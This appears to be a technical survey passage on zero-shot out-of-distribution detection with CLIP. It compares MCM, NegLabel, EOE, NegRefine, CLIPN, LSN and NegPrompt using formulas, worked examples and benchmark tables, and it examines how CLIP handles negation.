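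Their correction restores the level that MCM discards, which is how well the image matches the list in absolute terms. For each image it computes the original score, the level, and how much the best match stands out. It converts each of these into a percentile among 1,000 ID images and keeps the lowest, so an image that looks abnormal in any one respect gets a low score. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 on five datasets, with related ones grouped together, from 42.6% to 30.5%. The measure of level caught 81% of the OOD images that MCM had wrongly accepted and the correction caught. The correction needs ID images to compute the percentiles, in addition to those that set the threshold.

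Newer methods perform much better than MCM on the four usual sets. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) lists results for eleven of them, including its own, with ImageNet-1k as ID. Ten have a lower average FPR95 than the 42.74% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM with the same size of CLIP model, and the paper's own method has the lowest, at 18.53%. Tamang and colleagues conclude that the raw similarities of a pretrained model are often insufficient for reliable detection. The comparison is somewhat uneven because these methods add ID photographs, further training or extra words to what MCM uses.

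## NegLabel: adding words for what is not on the list

MCM compares an image only with the names on the user's list. CLIP would probably match a photograph of a piano with the word "piano", but MCM can't use that match if "piano" isn't on the list. NegLabel adds thousands of dictionary words, called negative labels, to the comparison, so that an OOD image can match one of them better than any listed name.

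### Forerunners that named the outliers

The earliest version of the idea assumed that the user already had the right words. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the $K$ ID names together with $M$ names of OOD classes and took a softmax over all of them. Their score is the share of probability that falls on the ID names. If $s_i$ is the image's cosine similarity with the $i$-th ID name and $n_j$ its similarity with the $j$-th added name, the score is

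$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the ten extra names raised AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%. When the OOD images were photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.05% to 99.67%. Fort and colleagues reached about 96% when they tried the CIFAR task themselves, so the extra names brought CLIP close to human performance.

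They had in mind users who know which outliers to expect but have no pictures of them. In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected that relying on this knowledge isn't practical in the real world. For example, a factory can list its common defects, but not every object that might fall on the conveyor belt.

Their own method, ZOC, gets the extra names from the image. They trained a text decoder on captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset to describe an image from its CLIP encoding. At each position in the description, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words, and the words from all positions become the added names. It uses the same formula as Fort and colleagues, reversed so that a high value means OOD. Its average AUROC over five benchmarks of small images was 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for the maximum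 softmax probability on CLIP.

The decoder doesn't have to find the correct name. In one example, the ID classes were six animals and vehicles, and the OOD image showed a boat. The decoder never produced "boat", but its other words matched the image well enough for ZOC to flag it. Wrongly flagging an ID image is harder to avoid. For an ID image of an espresso, the decoder produced "coffee", which took so much probability away from "espresso" that ZOC treated the image as OOD. The decoder describes ID images too, and a good description will often contain a near-synonym of the correct class.

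ZOC also did badly on longer lists. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it for ImageNet-1k, using the multimodal language model LLaVA to describe the images and ChatGPT to remove words that resembled the class names. The rebuilt version had an average FPR95 of 85.19%, against 43.93% for MCM. A competitor's reconstruction may not be the best possible version of ZOC, but the result suggests that better descriptions alone don't solve the synonym problem.

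### How NegLabel chooses its words

Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, uses one fixed set of negative labels for all images. It selects them from tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, without using any images.

The procedure, called NegMining, puts every candidate and every class name into the prompt "The nice ⟨label⟩." and encodes them with CLIP's text encoder. Let $t_w$ be the vector of a candidate word $w$ and $t_k$ that of the $k$-th class name. The distance between the candidate and the whole label list is

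$$d(w) = \mathrm{percentile}_{5}\big\{-\cos(t_w, t_k) : k = 1, \dots, K\big\}$$

NegMining keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances. It takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and the user has to run it once per label list.

With a thousand classes, the fifth percentile is the distance to roughly the fiftieth-closest class name. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to the distance to the closest name because a single unusual class could otherwise distort the ranking. But a word that means almost the same as one class can still be selected if it is far from nearly all the others. This is likely to happen with a flower name when the list has few flowers. Using the closest name instead was worse overall, with an average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k of 26.81%, compared with 25.40% at the fifth percentile. Percentiles from the fifth to the fiftieth gave almost the same result.

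### What one word does to the score

NegLabel uses Fort and colleagues' formula with a temperature of 0.01. The table shows the results for the three-name example from the previous section, with one negative label added. The similarities are again invented.

| Photograph | Similarities with the listed names | Similarity with the negative label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
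| ID, one clear match | 0.25, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| ID, resembles two classes | 0.25, 0.25, 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| ID, one clear match, negative label nearly a synonym | 0.25, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without a negative label, all four scores would be exactly 1. For the OOD photograph, the exponentials of the three listed names add up to about 1.5 times $e^{26}$, and the negative label contributes $e^{30}$, which is about 54.6 times $e^{26}$. The listed names therefore hold only 1.5/56.1 of the total, or 0.03. The photograph that resembles two classes scored badly with a low-temperature MCM, but it scores well here because the numerator adds up all the ID names, so it doesn't matter how the probability is divided among them. A negative label can also lower the score of an ordinary ID image. In the last row, a near-synonym of the right class halves it.

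NegLabel needs a low temperature, whereas MCM works best at a high one. At a high temperature, the NegLabel score depends only on the average similarity with the ID names minus the average similarity with the negative labels, so one excellent match among thousands of words barely changes it. At $\tau = 1$, the first two photographs in the table would score 0.741 and 0.750. When Jiang and colleagues gave CLIP the true names of the OOD classes on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, FPR95 was 64.20% at temperature 1 and 14.69% at temperature 0.01.

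### Grouping

Ten thousand negative labels can lower an ID image's score even if none of them describes the image. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.25 with its class name and 0.15 with every negative label. Each negative label contributes only $e^{-10}$ as much as the class name, but together the 10,000 labels contribute 0.45 times as much, and the score drops to 0.69.

NegLabel therefore divides the negative labels into 100 groups of 100. It computes a score for each group, using the full list of ID names each time, and averages the results. In the example, every group now gives 0.995. Grouping also limits the effect of a badly chosen negative label. A near-synonym at 0.25 halves its own group's score but lowers the overall average only to about 0.99.

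The same arithmetic also weakens a single good match. If the OOD photograph in the table matched one negative label at 0.30 and all the others at 0.15, its average would also be about 0.99, and the detector could hardly distinguish it from the ID image with the synonym. With grouping, an OOD image must match words in many groups to be detected. This seems to happen often enough, presumably because a large dictionary has many words for related things. Grouping lowered average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, and any number of groups from 50 to 1,000 gave nearly the same result.

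### Do more words always help?

Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical argument that more negative labels improve detection. They simplify the score to a count: the detector checks whether the image's similarity with each negative label exceeds some fixed value, and the more labels match, the more likely the image is to be OOD. Suppose each label matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, and that the matches are independent. For large $M$ the counts roughly follow normal distributions. If the threshold accepts a share $\lambda$ of ID images, the share of OOD images it accepts is

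$$\mathrm{FPR}_\lambda = \Phi\left(\frac{z_\lambda\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\lambda$ its $\lambda$-quantile, 1.645 for 95%. Because $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$, the expression falls towards zero as $M$ grows. The reason is familiar from opinion polls. The gap between the two average counts grows in proportion to $M$, but their random spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$.

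The prediction is very optimistic. With $p_1 = 1\%$ and $p_2 = 2\%$, the formula gives a false positive rate of 14% for 1,000 words and about one in a billion for 10,000. No published result looks like that, probably because the formula assumes the words match independently. A photograph that matches "marigold" will probably also match "sunflower" and "petal", so the three matches aren't independent evidence.

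Even a very weak dependence changes the conclusion. If every pair of matches has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the count is $1 + (M-1)\rho$ times larger, and $M$ words are only worth

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.001 and the same $p_1$ and $p_2$, 10,000 words are worth about 909, and the false positive rate is 16%. However many words one adds, it stays above roughly 14%.

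If the words are treated as random draws from the dictionary, their matches are independent only for a given image. FPR95 is a rate over many images, and some images match more words than others. A crowded street scene matches more than a plain mug does. This variation has the same effect as a correlation between words. In the example, a correlation of 0.001 arises if the share of matching words varies between ID images with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the average of 1%. Real images probably vary more than that.

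Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that words added later may distinguish ID from OOD images less well, or may overlap in meaning with earlier ones and violate the assumption. In an appendix, they give each word its own match probability, so the proof no longer assumes that all words are alike. But it still adds up independent matches, so it doesn't deal with the main problem.

Their experiments show where adding words stops helping. The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k for words chosen with NegMining and for words drawn at random from WordNet.

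| Number of negative labels | Chosen by NegMining | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 5,000 | 26.63% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The random column is the better test of independence because NegMining takes the most distant words first, so its later words differ in kind from its earlier ones. The average quality of random words stays the same however many are used, so the theory would predict steady improvement. Yet going from 1,000 to 50,000 words gains less than two points. This doesn't refute the theorem, because NegLabel's actual score is more complicated than a count, but it does suggest that added words soon repeat information from earlier ones. The simple count does even worse, with an FPR95 of 60.97% when Jiang and colleagues tried it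 with 10,000 words.

In the NegMining column, the 100 most distant words are useless. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words are far from OOD images as well as from ID images. The choice of words from the selected 10,000 also matters. Ten random groups of 100 gave an FPR95 of 27.48%, much better than the 36.14% from the 1,000 most distant words. Using a spread of moderately distant words seems to help more than using a large number of them.

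### Results on ImageNet-1k

With 10,000 negative labels and the same CLIP-B model, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21% on the four usual OOD sets. Jiang and colleagues' run of MCM had 43.93% and 90.82%. NegLabel also did better than the older scores, which were applied to a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. Energy was among the best of these, with an FPR95 of 39.89%. The extra comparisons take about a millisecond per image.

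FPR95 varied widely among the datasets in this average, from 1.91% on iNaturalist to 20.53% on SUN, 35.59% on Places and 43.56% on Textures. The iNaturalist images in this benchmark show plants, while ImageNet has many animals and foods, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the excellent result to this difference. WordNet probably also contains words for many of these plants, so NegLabel may have had the names of the outlier classes in advance, as Fort and colleagues' method did. Jiang and colleagues consider the comparison fair as long as the dictionary is large and nobody chose its words with the test in mind. This seems reasonable, since a real user could use the same dictionary.

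Their run with the true OOD names shows how much a better choice of words could still improve detection. The true names lowered FPR95 only from 1.91% to 1.47% on iNaturalist, but from 43.56% to 24.88% on Textures. On Places, FPR95 was still 25.32%, so about a quarter of those images score as ImageNet classes even when CLIP is given the correct names.

Some of NegLabel's advantage over MCM comes from its prompt wording. With the ordinary prompt "A photo of a ⟨label⟩." its FPR95 was 36.78%, 11 points worse than with "The nice ⟨label⟩." and only 7 points better than MCM. Jiang and colleagues compared prompts, numbers of words and percentiles on the same four OOD sets that they used for the main result, so that result may be somewhat better than a new user should expect.

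The choice of dictionary matters even more, although the NegLabel paper describes the method as robust across sources of words. A general list of English nouns and adjectives gave a respectable false positive rate of 30.59%, but 10,000 negative labels taken from English Wikipedia article titles gave 47.78%, slightly worse than MCM, which uses no extra words. Titles in French gave 54.65%.

NegLabel's advantage is most convincing on ID images in an unusual style. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, MCM's FPR95 rose to 70.13%, while NegLabel's rose only to 27.42%. A sketch of a dog may match several breeds about equally well in CLIP, which reduces the top class's lead over the others, on which MCM depends. NegLabel can still recognize the sketch as ID if it matches the listed names as a whole better than the negative labels.

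### Near OOD, where distant words help least

NegMining selects words far from the label list, but a near-OOD image shows something close to a listed class. If the list contains many animals, most other animal names will be close to dozens of its classes, and NegMining will tend to leave them out. An image of an unlisted animal may then have no good negative label to match.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found improvements over MCM on the small ImageNet subsets with similar classes.

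| ID classes | OOD classes | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.50% | 1.68% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% |

The first difference means little, because Ming and colleagues had reported 5.00% for MCM on the same task. The second and fourth differences are large. Still, NegLabel accepts two in five OOD images when the list is ImageNet-100.

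*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports less favourable results for NegLabel. It tested zero-shot detectors with the full ImageNet-1k list on NINCO, one of the harder sets on which MCM had done badly in other work. NegLabel had an FPR95 of 68.70%, compared with 79.33% for MCM and 66.51% for CLIPN, which learns negative prompts through extra training. NegLabel therefore still accepted more than two thirds of the OOD images in NINCO, although it had nearly solved the task on iNaturalist.

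### Asking a language model for negative labels

For near OOD one would rather have words that are close to the listed classes without belonging to them. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get such words from a language model. Their method, EOE, sends it the label list and asks for things that look similar but are something else. A request about horses might produce "zebra", for example. EOE removes any answer that is already on the list and computes softmax probabilities over the listed and the suggested names together. Its score is

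$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i} p_i(x) - \beta \max_{j} q_j(x)$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the ID names, the $q_j$ those of the suggested names, and $\beta = 0.25$. An image loses score when a suggested name fits it well, on top of the probability that the suggested names already take from the listed ones.

EOE uses a different request for each kind of OOD image. For far OOD, the language model first sorts the ID classes into broad categories and then suggests unrelated things that look like those categories. For near OOD, it suggests lookalikes for each class. For fine-grained tasks, such as telling listed from unlisted bird species, it names other species. The user has to choose the request, and so has to guess what kind of outlier will turn up. Cao and colleagues describe the method as independent of prior knowledge about OOD data, but this is true only in the sense that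 the language model never sees any.

On four short lists of birds, cars, foods and pets, EOE had an average FPR95 of 0.21% against the four usual OOD sets. MCM had 2.68%, which gives the 2.47-point improvement in the paper's summary. The raw maximum similarity already reached 0.69% on these lists, so there was little left to gain. The summary also lists improvements of 12.68 points on ImageNet-1k with far OOD, 3.59 on fine-grained tasks and 2.13 on near OOD. Well-chosen lookalikes therefore helped least on near OOD, where they seem most needed, although EOE's near-OOD test used ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, where MCM's error rates were already fairly low.

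Concept Matching with Agent, another method from 2024, adds neutral phrases that describe no particular class. The method doesn't require guessing what the outliers are, and a neutral phrase is unlikely to be a synonym of an ID class. But a neutral phrase provides less information than a negative label that matches the image. If the phrase fits every image about equally well, it only sets a fixed level that the class names have to exceed, which is close to what the raw maximum already measures.

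### Filtering out bad negative labels

Since 2025, several papers have tried to remove the negative labels that harm detection. Ansari and colleagues examined errors made by CSP, an extension of NegLabel that combines adjectives with general nouns to make labels such as "pinnate-leaved item". They found three reasons why some ID images matched a negative label better than their own class.

Some negative labels are subcategories of an ID class. A photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy", but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy" and 0.342 with "african daisy". CLIP tends to give more specific names higher similarities, as it did here. In NegLabel's formula without grouping, these two labels alone wrongly reduce the image's score to about 0.03, as low as the OOD photograph's score in the example above.

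Other errors came from proper nouns. A photo of an ordinary beach matched "costa rica" at 0.315 and "beach" at only 0.275, probably because CLIP had learned to associate the country with pictures of its beaches. This may also be part of why Wikipedia titles work so badly, since many of them name people and places.

In the remaining errors, the best-matching word correctly describes something in the picture. For example, a photograph of a bee on a tickseed sunflower matched "tickseed sunflower" slightly better than "bee".

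In response, Ansari and colleagues developed NegRefine, which uses the language model Qwen2.5-14B to filter the negative labels. It removes a label if the model judges it to be a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten most similar ID names. They found WordNet's own category hierarchy unreliable for this purpose, partly because it places "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy". They argue that removing proper nouns loses little, since an OOD picture of Tobago can still match "island".

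Filtering can't help with the bee, because "tickseed sunflower" is a legitimate negative label. For such cases NegRefine joins an ID name and a negative label into one phrase and checks whether the phrase fits better than the negative label alone. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" had a similarity of 0.344, compared with 0.319 for the flower, which suggests that the bee is really there. If $u_{ij}$ is the similarity with the phrase made from ID name $i$ and negative label $j$, the additional score is

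$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{u_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{u_{ij}/\tau} + e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

and for this photograph the pair gives 0.92. NegRefine considers the five best ID names and the five best negative labels, which makes 25 phrases, and adds twice this score to NegLabel's. The phrases depend on the image, so the text encoder has to process new text during use, which NegLabel avoids.

Ansari and colleagues replaced three of the four usual OOD sets because many images in those three show ImageNet classes. The table gives FPR95 on the replacement sets. "Clean" is a hand-checked selection from twelve common OOD datasets.

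| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20% | 41.03% | 57.79% | 79.33% | 52.59% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

NegRefine improves most where NegLabel was weak, which supports the diagnosis that bad negative labels were part of the problem. But NegRefine still accepts 62% of the NINCO images, so there must be other causes.

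*NegAS* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects within an image, also found that many of NegLabel's words are meaningless. It takes candidate words from a language model and discards those whose meaning is too close to an ID class, which combines EOE's source of words with NegLabel's selection rule. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises such rules as heuristics that handle difficult false negatives badly. It instead corrects for the bias that comes from sampling negative labels from an unreliable source, and claims state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

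All these methods fix the words before processing any images, while later detectors such as AdaNeg and CoEvo adapt them during use. Tamang and colleagues avoid negative labels, arguing that methods that use them depend too heavily on how carefully the labels are constructed. Unlike NegLabel, however, their detector must be trained on a few labelled photographs of the ID classes.

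## CLIPN: teaching the text encoder to say no

NegLabel takes extra words from a dictionary because the label list has no words for what lies outside it. Another approach is to negate the names already on the list. If "cat" is on the list, "not a photo of a cat" describes every image of something else, without anyone having to guess what that is. An OOD image should match the negated form of every listed name, while an ID image should match all of them except the negated form of its own class name. CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt try this approach, but replace the word "not" with something learned because CLIP handles "not" badly.

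### What CLIP does with "not"

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, gave CLIP a photograph of an elephant and two texts, "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog". CLIP assigned the first a probability of 1.00. The word "not" does have some effect, though. For a picture that showed neither a dog nor a cat, CLIP assigned 0.71 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.29 to "a photo of a cat". Adding "not" to the cat text raised its probability to 0.66 and lowered the dog text's to 0.34. So negated text can match OOD images, as it should, but it also matches images of the class it negates.

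*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on a larger benchmark, NegBench, which has 79,000 examples. Its multiple-choice questions offer four descriptions of an image, so guessing gives 25%. The best result was 39%, from OpenAI's CLIP on one set of photographs. On another set, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative, but only 3% of the time, well below chance, when it was negative. The wrong options include false denials, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, and CLIP tends to choose them because "dog" matches the picture. Larger CLIP models did no better, nor did the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2.

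Part of the reason is probably that people seldom mention what a picture lacks when they caption it. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often don't match their images. Training on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negations raised CLIP's best NegBench accuracy from 39.2% to only 54.4%.

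Researchers disagree about why vision-language models struggle with negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes from how the models compare images with text, as well as from a shortage of data. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence that CLIP's vector space already has a direction for negation, and they could steer CLIP along it without fine-tuning. If they are right, CLIP already encodes some of the needed information, but ordinary matching by cosine similarity makes little use of it.

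### CLIPN's second text encoder

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder to CLIP that handles only negated texts. The new encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder. Training then changes its weights but leaves the image encoder and the original text encoder unchanged. The new encoder receives each caption inside a "no" prompt, which can be a handwritten phrase such as "a photo without" or sixteen learned vectors in place of such words.

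The training data are CC3M, about three million captioned images from the web. They include no photographs chosen for the user's classes, so Miyai and colleagues count CLIPN as a zero-shot method. For image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch, let $s_{ij}$ be the image's cosine similarity with the caption and $n_{ij}$ its similarity with the negated caption. The probability that the negated version fits better is

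$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{n_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{n_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The first loss pushes this probability down for an image and its own caption, and up for an image and any other caption in the batch of $N$:

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log(1 - q_{ii}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \log q_{ij}$$

If a picture's caption is "a dog on a beach", then "a photo without a dog on a beach" is false for that picture and presumably true for the others in the batch. Nobody has to label the images, but some of the training signals will be wrong, since a batch of 2,048 images may well contain a second dog on a beach.

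The second loss pushes each caption's vector $g_i$ and its negated version $g_i^{\text{no}}$ apart:

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(2 - \lVert g_i - g_i^{\text{no}} \rVert\big)$$

All vectors have length 1, so the distance is at most 2, which it reaches when the two point in opposite directions. (The published formula has the 2 outside the sum, but then the loss wouldn't fall to zero at that point, as the paper says it does.)

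Reaching this minimum would actually make the second encoder useless. If every negated vector were the exact opposite of the original, then $n_{ij} = -s_{ij}$ and

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2 s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

which depends only on the similarity that CLIP already computes. CLIPN can therefore only gain from the second encoder if the negated vectors are something other than exact opposites, and the first loss presumably keeps them from becoming so. In combination the losses do help. Adding the second loss raised the average AUROC on the usual ImageNet-1k test from 91.0% to 93.1%.

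### One image, two decision rules

At test time, class names replace the captions. CLIPN uses the original text encoder to compute the ordinary class probabilities $p_i$, and it also computes a "no" probability $q_i$ for each class. As an example with invented similarities, suppose the classes are dog, wolf and horse, the picture shows a fox, and $\tau$ is 0.01.

| | Dog | Wolf | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
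| Similarity with the name | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Similarity with the "no" text | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Class probability $p_i$ | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| "No" probability $q_i$ | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Wang and colleagues' first rule, competing-to-win, takes the most probable class and rejects the image if that class's "no" probability is above one half. Here the most probable class is dog and its "no" probability is 0.731, so the rule correctly rejects the fox image.

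The other rule, agreeing-to-differ, adds an "unknown" class with probability

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_{i} p_i\, q_i$$

and rejects the image if this exceeds every class probability. For the fox it is $0.953 \times 0.731 + 0.047 \times 0.982 = 0.743$, which is less than 0.953, so the rule accepts the fox as a dog. To reject it, the "no" probability for dog would have to exceed about 0.95. In general, the more confident the original classifier is, the closer to 1 the "no" probability has to be, which is awkward in a method meant to catch confident mistakes.

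Neither rule needs a threshold, so neither needs the sample of ID images that MCM requires. The published FPR95 and AUROC don't test this advantage, because Wang and colleagues computed them by turning the rules into ordinary detection scores: one minus the top class's "no" probability, and one minus the probability of "unknown". The fox's scores of 0.27 and 0.26 are fairly low, so a threshold on either score might well flag it as OOD.

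The CLIPN paper does test agreeing-to-differ without a threshold on small images, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. The method wrongly accepted 45 OOD images, compared with 171 for the maximum softmax probability at a threshold of 0.9. This count leaves out wrongly rejected ID images, so a rule that rejected every image would get the best possible count, zero.

### Negative prompts learned from ID images

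LSN and NegPrompt keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen and learn from labelled photographs of the ID classes. They build on prompt learning, which replaces the words around a class name with vectors adjusted in training. CoOp, the standard version, learns only positive prompts, which are equivalent to phrases like "a photo of a".

LSN, short for "Learn to Say No", is the method of Nie and colleagues. It learns separate negative prompts for each class, three per class in their experiments. If $n_c$ is an image's similarity with a negative prompt for class $c$, and the image belongs to class $y$, training maximises

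$$\frac{e^{-n_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{-n_c/\tau}}$$

A photograph of a cat should therefore be less similar to the negative prompt for "cat" than to the negative prompts for other classes. Another loss keeps the three prompts for each class distinct.

The detection score is the MCM score for the positive prompts minus the smallest softmax value among the negative ones, with temperatures of 1 and 5. By the same approximation as for MCM, with $K$ classes and bars for averages,

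$$S_{\text{LSN}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[\big(\max_c s_c - \bar{s}\big) + \frac{\bar{n} - \min_c n_c}{5}\right]$$

An image scores high if one name fits it unusually well and one negative prompt fits it unusually badly.

NegPrompt comes from Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It learns only two negative prompts and uses them for all classes, inserting each class name in turn. With ImageNet-1k this gives 2,000 negative vectors, which enter the denominator of an MCM-type score:

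$$S_{\text{NegPrompt}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau} + \sum_{l=1}^{2}\sum_{j} e^{n_{l,j}/\tau}}$$

They compete with the class names for probability much as NegLabel's dictionary words do.

Training first learns a positive prompt with CoOp and freezes it, then uses three losses to train the negative prompts. The first loss pushes each ID image's softmax over all the negative vectors toward uniform. The second keeps each negative vector close to the positive vector of the same class, so that it isn't far from every image. The third pushes a class's two negative vectors apart. Li, Pang and colleagues describe the first loss as moving the negative vectors away from ID images, but as written, it only makes the similarities equal and doesn't lower them.

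The order of training matters a great deal. Learning positive and negative prompts together raised FPR95 to 90.07% and lowered ID classification accuracy to 62.8%.

### Classes with no training images

Sharing the prompts across classes lets NegPrompt cover classes for which the user has no photographs. The learned vectors contain nothing specific to one class, because they were trained to work with every class name in the training set. A user can put a new name in the slot, and the text encoder, whose own training text included the name in many other contexts, produces negative vectors for it. LSN can't do this, because its negative prompts are specific to each class, so those for "cat" can't be used for "truck".

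Li, Pang and colleagues tested this by training on images from only the first 100 ImageNet classes, all animals, and then using all thousand class names. The table gives average FPR95 on the four usual OOD sets. LoCoOp is a prompt-learning method without negative prompts.

| Method | Images from all classes | Images from 10% of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94% | 45.28% |
| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% |
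| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% |

The paper lists CoOp's average in the first column as 51.68%, but CoOp's four results there average 38.94%, close to the 38.83% that Nie and colleagues found. NegPrompt therefore lowers CoOp's FPR95 by about 16 points, not the roughly 28 that the paper claims.

NegPrompt's performance drops by less than three points when it is trained without images from 900 of the classes. The drop is larger when the ID and OOD classes are similar. With half of ImageNet's hunting dog classes as ID and other four-legged animals as OOD, training on only a tenth of the ID classes raised FPR95 from 7.60% to 19.89%.

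Miyai and colleagues object that the test also includes ID images from the classes used in training, which leaves performance on new classes unclear. They propose a stricter version in which only new classes count as ID, chosen to be unlike the training classes. The objection is fair in principle, but it probably matters little on ImageNet-1k, where nine tenths of the ID images come from new classes. Even if every rejected ID image came from a new class, the detector would still accept about 94.4% of the images from new classes.

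### Results and costs

The table compares the methods on the usual ImageNet-1k test.

| Detector | Images used in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | CC3M | 38.59% | 86.35% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | CC3M | 31.10% | 93.10% |
| LSN | 64 per ID class | 30.22% | 92.96% |
| NegLabel | None | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| NegPrompt | 16 per ID class | 23.01% | 94.81% |

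NegLabel beats both CLIPN and LSN without any training. Some of CLIPN's lead over MCM may also come from starting with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a different web dataset from OpenAI's. The raw maximum similarity had an FPR95 of 52.49% with that model, compared with the 69.08% that Ming and colleagues reported for OpenAI's model.

CLIPN's training takes ten passes through CC3M, or roughly 15,000 steps, on four GPUs. It has to be done only once per CLIP model, and the result works with any label list. Detection then takes almost no extra computation. LSN and NegPrompt train far fewer parameters but need images of the user's own classes. On ImageNet-1k, LSN uses 64,000 and NegPrompt 16,000. LSN also takes twice as long as CoOp in both training and use. Its negative prompts do poorly with few images, so Nie and colleagues used more than the usual 16 per class.

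On harder tests the advantage of negative prompts is less clear. Li, Pang and colleagues divided ImageNet into ID and OOD classes in four ways, and NegPrompt had the lowest average FPR95, 8.18%. But the maximum logit, which uses no negative prompts, had an average of 11.55%, better than CLIPN's 13.53%.

CLIPN has done reasonably well against NegLabel in later comparisons, including the NINCO test in the previous section. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) found CLIPN better with CIFAR-10 images (50.67% vs. 72.09%) or textures (37.74% vs. 56.11%) as OOD, but NegLabel better with house numbers or scenes. The paper's own method, which also learns positive and negative prompts, improved on CLIPN's CIFAR-10 result by only 1.6 points, less than the reported variation between runs. *TINS* (2026) combines the two approaches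 by starting from dictionary words and learning its negative semantics during use.

### Negation, or more directions?

A detector could do well on all these tests without representing negation. It only needs extra vectors that are closer to OOD images than to ID images, and a vector can have this property whatever its text means. A detector that represented negation would match a photograph of a dog to "no cat" better than to "no dog", and the same "no" would work with any class name.

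LSN's prompts probably don't meet this requirement. In its loss, $-n_c$ is the image's similarity to the opposite of the negative vector. Flipping all the negative vectors turns the formula into CLIP's ordinary classification formula, so LSN is in effect training a second classifier with the signs reversed. An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports this reading. They used only the negative prompts, on 100 ImageNet classes, and either removed the class names or shared the prompt across classes.

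| Negative prompts | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Separate for each class, with the class name | 21.94% |
| Separate for each class, without the class name | 22.48% |
| Shared by all classes, with the class name | 81.27% |

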